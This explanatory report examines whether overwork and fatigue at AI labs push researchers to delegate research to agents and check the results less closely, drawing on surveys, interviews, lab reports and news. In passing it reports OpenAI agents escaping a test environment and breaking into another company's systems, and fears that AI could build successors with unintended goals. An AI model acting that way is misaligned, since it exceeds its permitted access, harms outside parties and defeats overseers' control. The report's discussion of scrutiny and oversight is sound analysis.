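# Researcher workload and fatigue as drivers of enthusiasm for automated AI research

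## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Much of it happens inside labs, the companies and large teams that train the most capable AI models. Staff there give tasks to agents, which are AI models that take many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. By late 2026 agents were doing a substantial share of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs. The agents had become much better, which is reason enough to use them. It is also possible that many researchers are tired and have more work than they can do, so they welcome anything that takes a task off their hands and then check the results less closely.

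Suppose it is four o'clock on a Friday, and a researcher has until six to recommend whether a new mixture of training data should go into her lab's next large model. An agent ran the comparison overnight, and its summary shows a two-point gain on a standard test, with a chart and the code attached. To check the result properly, she would have to read the code, make sure that both models trained for the same number of steps, and look for test questions that had leaked into the new data. That would take about two hours, and she also has results from three other agents to review.

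If she signs off without looking, one explanation runs through four steps:

1. Researchers at the labs are overloaded.
2. Overload makes them keener to delegate research to agents.
3. They check work less carefully when they have delegated it for that reason.
4. Errors therefore survive that a more careful check would have caught.

Delegation here means giving a task to an AI model instead of doing it oneself, with or without checking the result. Checking is scrutiny only if the person doing it could discover that the result is wrong, so a glance at a chart would not count. Time spent, checks made and errors caught are all measures of scrutiny.

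Her decision fits the four steps, but it also fits a duller story in which she has simply weighed the costs. Let p be the chance that the result is wrong, q the chance that a two-hour check would catch the mistake, and L the number of working hours the lab loses if the mistake gets through. Let v be the value of an hour, meaning what she gives up by spending one more hour on this task, which rises with the amount of other work waiting. Checking pays when

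p × q × L > 2v

Take some invented values: p = 0.1, q = 0.7 and L = 40. The left side comes to 2.8. In a quiet week, with v = 1, the check costs 2 and she should do it. In a crowded week, with v = 1.5, it costs 3 and she should sign off. Overload has still reduced scrutiny, and some errors will still get through, but nothing has gone wrong with her reasoning. (Her estimate of L may be far too low, of course, particularly if other people would bear most of the cost of a flawed model.)

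### Workload, fatigue and burnout

Workload is how much a person has to do in the time available, including how many tasks they have to handle at once. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform after long wakefulness or effort, and rest relieves it. Burnout lasts longer. Christina Maslach, a psychologist whose burnout questionnaire is the most widely used, describes it as a response to stress at work with three parts: exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a sense of achieving little. The World Health Organization uses nearly the same three parts in the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which lists burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

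A person can have a heavy workload, fatigue or burnout without the other two. A researcher with six projects who sleeps well and enjoys the work has a heavy workload but is neither fatigued nor burnt out. The father of a newborn may be badly fatigued in a week when he has almost no work scheduled. Burnout is harder to separate from fatigue because exhaustion is part of it, but someone can return rested from a long holiday to a light schedule and still feel drained by the thought of the job and doubt that any of it matters.

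The distinction matters because each condition would affect a different part of the Friday decision. Workload raises v. Fatigue probably lowers q, since a tired reader is more likely to miss the leaked test questions. If q falls to 0.4, the left side drops to 1.6 and the check is no longer worth doing even in a quiet week. Burnout might not change v or q, but a cynical researcher may stop caring about L. A lab that wanted more checking would have to cut the queue of tasks if the problem were workload, and send people home to sleep if it were fatigue.

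Research on automation describes two ways people fail to check automated systems, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to commission errors, where a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. Complacency is checking a system less often than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

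If the researcher recommends the new data because of a gain that isn't real, she makes a commission error. If she never looks for leaked questions because the agent did not mention any, she makes an omission error. On the numbers above, signing off would be complacent in the quiet week but not in the crowded one. A fall in checking therefore does not establish complacency unless one also knows how reliable the agent is and what the person's time is worth.

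### Enthusiasm as opinion and as use

Enthusiasm for automated AI research can mean thinking it is a good thing or doing a lot of it, and people often show one without the other. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how heavily its researchers use agents, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people at length, and found both hope and concern as AI use radically changed the workplace.

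Researchers can use automation more without being enthusiastic about it. Their manager may expect it, or they may see colleagues finishing twice as many experiments. The safety concern depends on use, because an unchecked result does the same damage regardless of who approved of the method. But the claim that overload makes researchers enthusiastic is partly about attitudes, and usage logs alone can't show whether it's true.

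### How much research agents can do

OpenAI had set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company reported that it had met the goal. By an intern it meant a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to occupy a skilled person for several days. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The agents also needed help: over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention in the previous six months. (The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, not how long the agent ran.)

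OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so some of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

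The remaining 54% includes tasks that succeeded after somebody stepped in, and presumably many failures that anyone would notice, such as a program that crashes, so it is not the chance that the Friday result is wrong. The need for scrutiny depends on how often an agent hands over work that looks finished but is wrong, and a success rate does not isolate those cases. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks with an outcome it could verify. The uncertain tasks it left out may well be where a careful human reader can contribute most.

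In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how far its model Claude has taken over the company's research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a research group's attempt to list the tasks that make up AI development. Epoch AI divided the work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI plays no part. At higher levels it assists, then collaborates, then leads, and at 5 it works on its own with little or no human involvement.

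As of August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or did more in over 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take, so the 26% is a share of work by time, based on an AI model's ratings. It is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

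Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the definition of "leads" as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. They point out that this doesn't require the human to understand the output. The task falls into the same category whether the human approves it after a two-hour replication or after a glance at the chart. They criticize intervention rates for a similar reason, since a researcher may step in after reading the code and finding it wrong, or just because the output looks odd, without having read anything.

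There is some outside evidence that AI assistance has sped up the work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A summary by Globaia attributes the acceleration mainly to AI helping researchers, with AI not yet able to make highly significant contributions alone to the most important parts of training. A person therefore still reviews the results, and how carefully they do so makes a difference.

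### What evidence would support or undercut each step

Long hours are only indirect evidence that researchers are overloaded. Someone who works seventy hours a week because she enjoys it, with nothing overdue, may have a manageable workload. Better evidence would be counts of open tasks, planned work that people drop for lack of time, and answers to standard workload questionnaires, ideally compared with figures for earlier years or for researchers elsewhere. If lab staff worked long hours but mostly said they had time for what they needed to do, the explanation would fail, because it assumes they are overloaded.

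Better agents, rather than overload, could explain why researchers delegate more. OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and a well-rested workforce would presumably have delegated more over that period too. Rising agent use is therefore very weak evidence that overload drives delegation. A much better test would compare the same researchers on similar tasks in busy and quiet weeks. If they delegated more when their queues were long, that would support the claim. If they handed over the monitoring of training runs but kept the serving code for themselves, however busy they were, the quality of the agents would be the better explanation. Delegation could also add to overload, since each task an agent finishes gives a person more to read.

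The claim that people check work less *because of why they delegated it* is harder to test, because it depends on a motive. Testing it would require records of how researchers checked similar tasks, some delegated under pressure and others because the agent was the better choice. Low scrutiny of agents' work would not be enough evidence, because the agents may be reliable enough to justify it. A weaker claim is that overloaded people check less, whatever their reason for delegating. This is easier to test and covers most of the practical worry. Equal care in busy and quiet weeks would count against both claims.

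Showing that errors get past review requires knowing the right answers. An experimenter can plant mistakes in agents' results and count how many the reviewers miss, or a lab can rerun a sample of accepted experiments some months later. Scrutiny might fall without letting more errors through, because the checks people drop may have rarely found anything, or because automated tests and colleagues who use the results later may catch the same mistakes.

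No published study appears to follow one group of researchers through all four steps, so any case for the whole claim has to combine findings about different people, which weakens it. For example, evidence that pilots miss faults when they are busy, combined with evidence that AI researchers are busy, makes it more likely that AI researchers miss faults. How much more likely depends on how similar the two jobs are.

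## How hard do people at AI labs work, and why?

The highest figure for working hours at the labs comes from an October 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025). It reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the reporters that everyone was working all the time and nobody was taking a holiday. However, the article names no source for this range, and none of the people interviewed by name gave a weekly total. The range also applies to a fairly small group, mostly people who improve the core models or build new capabilities into products. They often stay after lower-paid colleagues have gone home.

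People at the top of the range are almost certainly sleeping too little. A week has 168 hours, so someone who works 100 of them and sleeps eight hours a night has 12 left, less than two a day for meals, travel and everything else. Someone who works 70 hours and sleeps the same amount has six hours a day left, so a person can have a very heavy workload and still get enough sleep.

In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports the same interviews in slightly weaker terms, saying that the pushes sometimes lasted several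 weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. If that version is right, 90 hours may have been the worst week rather than a typical one.

One former OpenAI employee told the BBC that they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, and now work 50 to 60 at another AI startup, except before a release. Because the same person worked at both companies, the drop suggests that the employer made some of the difference. But this is one account, from someone who left OpenAI and also described frequent crisis meetings and "super cut-throat" performance reviews. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the BBC.

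Managers say they expect fewer hours than people work in the most extreme cases. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini, the company's main AI model, that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, Fortune (2025) reported.

Spending records can help check when people work without relying on anyone's memory. *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025), from the expense-management company Ramp, compared when employees of San Francisco businesses used company cards for restaurants, delivery and takeout in January to August 2025 and in the same months of 2024. The share of these transactions made between noon and midnight on Saturdays was clearly larger in 2025. This is decent evidence that more people were working on Saturdays, but the data cover businesses of every kind, not only AI labs, and don't show how long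 anyone worked.

### How good the evidence is

Most of these accounts come from people who agreed to talk to a journalist, many of them anonymously. Someone at a lab with a light workload has little reason to do so. Nobody appears to have checked the reported hours against diaries or building records, and people can easily count an evening spent half-watching a training run as work. The many articles about 100-hour weeks add little to the Journal's reporting. *Overwork is so back* (Axios, 2025), for example, repeats the Journal's figures.

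Nathan Lambert, who helps build the openly released Olmo models, wrote about long hours in Interconnects' *Burning out* soon after the Journal's article. He says that plenty of the talk about them is showing off on social media, but that enough of it is real to affect him and his friends. The evidence as a whole seems to support this. Some people at the leading labs work extremely long weeks, at least for a while before a release, but it is unknown what share of the research staff they make up, or whether the typical researcher works 50 hours a week or 75.

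Burnout is even harder to judge, because nobody appears to have published a survey of lab staff that uses a validated burnout scale. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) comes closest. It surveyed people in software development using the job demands–resources model, in which burnout results when a job demands more than the worker's resources, such as autonomy or time to learn, can support. Participants rated four statements about burnout from 1 to 5 and also responded to statements about demands, such as "I often have to do more work than I can do well". Recruitment was broad enough to include people who build AI, but a general sample of software workers can't show how burned out researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic are.

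Anthropic has surveyed its staff about AI, and could easily have asked them whether they had more work than they could do well. The labs publish some figures that bear indirectly on workload. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the number of experiments per researcher was higher in mid-August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents run many of those experiments, so the number could rise without anyone working longer.

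### How competition lengthens the week

A lab finds out how its work compares with its rivals' when it releases a model, and the lab and outside groups publish the model's scores on standard tests also used for rival models. Lambert, who rowed for Cornell, compares this to elite sport, where a crew trains for months and learns how well it has prepared only when it races, a few times a year. Until the release, the team doesn't know what score will be good enough, so it can always find a reason to run another experiment.

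Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told Olson and Bobrowsky that extraordinary advances were arriving every few months. He also said the work was hard to schedule, because nobody knows exactly what a training run will produce until it has finished. If a run ends on a Saturday with a strange result, somebody has to look at it that day or lose two days.

Lambert says each improvement also takes more effort than it used to. Around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, had perhaps two or three separate steps. Now whole teams merge and sequence many intermediate versions of a model, work that one or two people used to manage. He sees about as many easy improvements as he did a year earlier, but each takes more labour or computing power, and people have to keep more of the system in their heads.

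Labs are competing for a small pool of experienced researchers, which makes it hard to hire more people to share the work. At least one lab has also argued for smaller teams. When Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that each person would become "more load-bearing", according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. By then, Meta had offered multimillion-dollar pay packages to researchers at rival companies, and an employer that pays so much for one person will want a lot of work in return.

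Researchers have their own reasons to hurry. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in July 2026 that some worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of developing models. If they are right, it makes sense to earn as much as possible now. Lambert describes a similar pressure on whole teams, which are losing their chance to build a cutting-edge model as the standard rises.

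This makes the claim about overload harder to test. Suppose the researchers in a survey who worked the longest hours were also the most enthusiastic about automated AI research. Tiredness might explain it, but so might a belief that automation is coming soon, which would give people reason both to work hard while their skills are scarce and to take the new methods seriously. The survey would need to include questions about that belief too.

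Automation also makes it matter more which lab is ahead. A lab whose models can do research gets better models sooner, and those models can then do more of the research. If this loop is strong, a lead of three months could grow into a lead of a year, and the labs behind might never catch up. If research still has to wait for computing power or human decisions, the loop will be weak, and a rival can copy the idea and catch up as usual. Nobody knows how strong the loop is, but a lab that thinks a lasting lead is even fairly likely has a strong reason to try to be first.

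### Why a lab keeps racing when its staff want to slow down

Many people at the leading AI labs would like AI development to be slower. In July 2026, employees of these labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 signatories and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names senior signatories including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

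The signatories said each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In a simple version, two labs can each race or slow down, and each lab scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented, and Lab A's comes first in each pair.

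| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for Lab A either way, and the same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. Persuading everyone at one lab that the pace is too fast wouldn't change this outcome, because they already preferred slowing together.

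The argument depends on the score of 4 for racing while the other lab holds back. Someone who thinks that racing could end in catastrophe might put it at 2.5. Each lab would then prefer to slow down as long as it was sure the other would, so the obstacle would be a lack of trust, and an agreement that both sides could verify might be enough. In the original game, each lab would still gain by cheating if it could get away with it.

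Lab leaders' statements in September 2026 fit the second version fairly well. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (roughly, making models do what people intend and noticing when they don't) well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. He called for a voluntary slowdown, but in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted, he also said the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause that week, arguing that China would not pause.

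The labs may be less trapped than this suggests. OpenAI suspended part of its model development in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so it was evidently able to stop for a while. A company that benefits from being ahead also has an obvious motive to argue that it cannot slow down alone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies more generally of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

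None of this is direct evidence of overload. The statement's signatories worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and someone can hold that view without being overworked. A slower race also might not shorten anyone's hours if the labs used the extra time for more safety testing.

### Long hours by choice

Many of the researchers Olson and Bobrowsky interviewed said the work had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they also said repeatedly that they chose it. Batson called the progress of AI the most interesting scientific question in the world, and said Anthropic's aim of building ethical AI motivated him to work hard. Sewak said she didn't want to leave good ideas unexplored, so she spent any free time on them.

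Lambert says many core staff at OpenAI plainly love what they do, and that such work doesn't feel like work, just as 20 hours of training a week felt easy to him as a student. But he also thinks the best researchers choose long hours because they expect to fall behind otherwise. There is always another experiment to run, another colleague's code to review or another paper to read.

The table of two labs also applies to two colleagues. Each might prefer that both work 50 hours, but if their manager ranks them against each other, each gains by working 70 whatever the other does. Both would truthfully say that nobody forced them to work those hours. Other people have less choice. Meta workers told the BBC that the company had "drafted" them onto AI teams with little warning, and a former employee said that anyone who refused would have to quit.

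Whether researchers work hard out of eagerness or fear may make little difference to how well they scrutinize results. In the Friday decision, v is high for a researcher with ten exciting ideas waiting, even if she loves the job, because she gives up a lot by spending two hours on a check. She also loses sleep if she works at midnight, even if she wants to be there. Lambert enjoys his work but reports that as he burns out, his writing gets worse and he becomes less able to spot technical dead ends. This is one person's self-report, but reviewing agents' results takes a similar skill.

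Interest in the work could also make people check more. A researcher who wants to know whether the new training data helps has more reason to open the code than a bored one. The interviews don't show which effect is larger, but they do show that at least one executive sees AI as the answer to long hours. Aparna Chennapragada, a product chief at Microsoft, told her staff that their AI should be the one working around the clock.

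### Distress that rest does not cure

Some lab staff are distressed for reasons that have little to do with their schedules. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened too, and that without a slowdown soon, AI had a strong chance of ending humanity in the near term (*AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, The News International, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

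A record of hours can't distinguish this kind of distress from overwork. In *An Alien Mind*, for example, Pachocki describes a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office after seeing early results from a new way of training models to reason. They spent the night trying to absorb the fact that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

The two causes can also occur together. The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models from outside the labs, had taken leave or sought counselling because of mental health difficulties. According to *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), four people with knowledge of the matter attributed this to the intense rounds of testing before each new model came out and to the speed at which the technology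 was spreading and improving. The labs' release dates set the institute's deadlines, even though it is not competing to build anything. More staff or longer breaks might help with the testing but would do little to reduce fear about the technology.

The difference matters because fear and tiredness could have opposite effects on researchers' enthusiasm for automating AI research. A tired researcher may be glad to let an agent take over. A frightened one may want to keep the work in human hands and read every line the agent produces, or may conclude that only AI can do safety research fast enough and delegate as much as possible. Counting all three as "burnt out" would hide the effect of fatigue on enthusiasm for automation.

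### The case of Lilian Weng

In July 2026 Lilian Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she had co-founded. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was rehiring her. She would work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their own more capable successors, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

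She may have set out to automate research because it had exhausted her, but a well-rested person could have made the same move for other reasons. Running a company is a different job from doing research, and she may have wanted to give up the first and keep the second. She was also the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, so the company's prospects may have played a part. OpenAI was a former employer with far more computing power, and recursive self-improvement was one of the most sought-after subjects in the field. Testing whether exhaustion was a motive would require comparing many exhausted and rested researchers who changed jobs, to see whether the exhausted ones moved towards automation more often.

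## What do lab researchers say about handing research to models?

Many people at the labs are pleased with what agents do for them day to day but afraid of where automation is heading. A researcher may be delighted that an agent repaired her training code in an hour and still think it would be dangerous to let agents run the whole lab. Overload could plausibly explain her delight, since busy people value help, but it would be a strange reason to believe that full automation is a good idea. There is little sign that most lab researchers believe this.

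### How worried researchers are

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team invited 182 people. It found some through papers or workshops on self-improving AI and others through professional contacts and earlier interviewees, so the sample leans towards people who had already thought about the subject.

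The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, what risks this posed, and how worried participants were about it compared with other AI risks. They also asked whether participants' colleagues were worried or excited. None of the 14 core questions covered workload or whether participants wanted agents to take over more of their work.

According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues cite the same study but report that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk, a number they took from a chart that groups participants by level of concern. Field's team made the charts by having Claude read each transcript and classify the person's position, with "unsure" as an option, whereas Field identified the broader themes himself. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at 20, so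 the gap could come from the two methods or from different thresholds for counting someone as concerned. Both numbers are a majority of a small, hand-picked group, and neither measures the share of AI researchers in general who are worried.

In 18 interviews, participants said that automating AI research would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the prospect of researchers losing their jobs or becoming irrelevant. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, his own account of the interviews, Field (2026) also describes more optimistic participants, who thought that people could still set the goals and benefit from faster science and better medicine.

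A much larger survey seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When asked for their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risks, such as human extinction. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%.

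The two studies conflict less than they seem to. O'Donovan's team asked about AI in general, not about automating AI research. They also asked for each respondent's single greatest worry, which produces a low percentage for almost every answer because someone who is very worried about extinction may be slightly more worried about fraud. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or other research organisations, and all of them answered in June and July 2024, when agents could do far less research. The survey describes the field at that time fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the views of lab staff in 2026.

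Combining the "outweigh" and "balance" answers also hides how many people have mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI and only 21% were plainly positive. If lab staff are similar, many would answer "yes and no" when asked whether they are enthusiastic.

Opinions from 2024 are also about a different technology. When Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers for Epoch AI, two expected that within five years agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments. Another thought that a productivity gain of 20–50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit. By March 2026, the median answer in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was that the company's newest model let them produce about four times as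 much as they would without any AI. (Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.)

### Why lab researchers and academics disagree

Most of the researchers Field's team interviewed at leading labs saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. Most of those who were not very concerned about the risks were also academics. Participants said that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the labs, where they then see it exceed expectations firsthand. Sceptics replied that the labs answer to investors and so have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

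Each group's workplace also affects how easily people can express some opinions. A lab researcher told Field and colleagues that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them. A PhD student said academics who bring up the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

This makes it hard to use universities as a comparison group for the overload claim. Suppose a survey found that lab researchers worked longer hours than academics and were keener on automating research. Long hours might have made them keener, but the labs may have hired people who were already keen. Comparing busy and less busy people within the same lab would be more informative.

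### Why the labs want to automate research

The labs mainly want faster progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, opens by claiming that delegating AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI predicted that same month that AI doing AI research would come to determine the pace of progress.

Once agents do most of a project, a lab has more and more to gain by handing over the remainder. Suppose agents do a share f of the work ten times faster than people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed, with each part waiting for the one before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

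1 / ((1 − f) + f/10)

If agents work ten times as fast as people, a project goes about 3.6 times as fast when they do 80% of the work, 5.3 times at 90%, and ten times at 100%, so handing over the last tenth nearly doubles the speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that this effect pushes labs to hand over whatever people still do, including review and eventually the big decisions, especially when they fear that a rival will build a lasting lead. They cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person to respond.

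That pressure would exist even if everyone at the lab worked normal hours, because even a well-rested reviewer takes much longer to read code than Claude takes to write it.

The labs also have more work than their staff can do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would otherwise not have happened, so delegating it didn't reduce any engineer's workload.

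The labour argument has more moral weight in safety research, where a shortage of people could leave dangerous problems unsolved. Anthropic gave agents an open question about whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The task was to close as much as possible of the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, if agents can do this more generally, a small safety team could test far more ideas than it could alone. Anthropic also considers that future models might solve alignment problems that people have not, or that small faults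 might compound as models build their successors.

Pachocki argues for speed on the grounds that we need defences against other AI. This argument depends on what attackers can do, and it would apply equally to a lab with plenty of staff.

A lab can therefore be short of researchers even if none of them are tired. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that human time was "a very key constraint on progress". If that researcher's lab doubled its research staff, they might all work reasonable hours, but the lab would probably still have more promising experiments than people to run them. A tired researcher has a more personal reason to delegate, which a week's holiday might remove. Usage logs look the same in both cases, because an agent does the experiment either way.

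The labs' stated reasons for handing research to models are also arguments meant for the public. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug at eleven at night may just be tired and want to stop working, and is probably not thinking about Amdahl's law.

### Mixed feelings among staff

Anthropic's June report includes remarks from employees' internal discussions, used with their permission. Some are enthusiastic. One person, who had started relying heavily on Claude about a year earlier, called the experience "a crazy adventure" and had not written any code for about five months. Another said "The future is now" and was impressed that Claude had produced good results in a day or two with very little help.

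Others felt that they had lost something. One employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help with getting a script to run. Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything, but this person thought of each request to it as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". On days when everything breaks, the same person doesn't understand why and realises they have lost track of their own work. (Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has likewise said that researchers are losing the will to take ownership of work done by models.)

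Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so readers can't tell from them how common each feeling is. The company seems to deserve credit for including the unhappy ones. None of the people quoted gave tiredness as a reason for using Claude.

Feeling that nothing one does matters is close to one part of burnout, the sense of achieving little. But in this case the automation appears to have caused the feeling. A survey finding that the heaviest users of agents were also the most burnt out would therefore not show that burnout leads people to delegate more, because delegation might have contributed to the burnout.

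Researchers outside the labs are uneasy too. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information described an identity crisis among researchers over the possibility that AI would automate their jobs. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a talk there called "What will be left for us to work on?" and told researchers not to worry. He argued that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs, so researchers will spend more time coming up with ideas and less time running experiments.

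Some evidence that summer supported his view. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a test in which an agent tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. They rejected both attempts, partly because neither contributed anything new. But the same newsletter reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, so it would be risky to plan a career on the assumption that AI will lack creativity.

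Narayanan's reassurance may not comfort everyone, even if he is right. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that coming up with hypotheses was quick compared with the coding and debugging that followed. If agents take over that work, researchers will keep the part they consider most creative but lose most of what used to fill their days. Some will be glad to stop debugging, while others will miss it or wonder how many researchers a lab needs if their only job is to come up with ideas.

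### How people can use agents all day and still be alarmed

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement appeared on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By November, Pistillo and colleagues put the number of signatures at 1,386. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research". According to Fortune (2026), one of the signatories' central concerns was that AI systems might help build their successors while pursuing goals their developers never intended.

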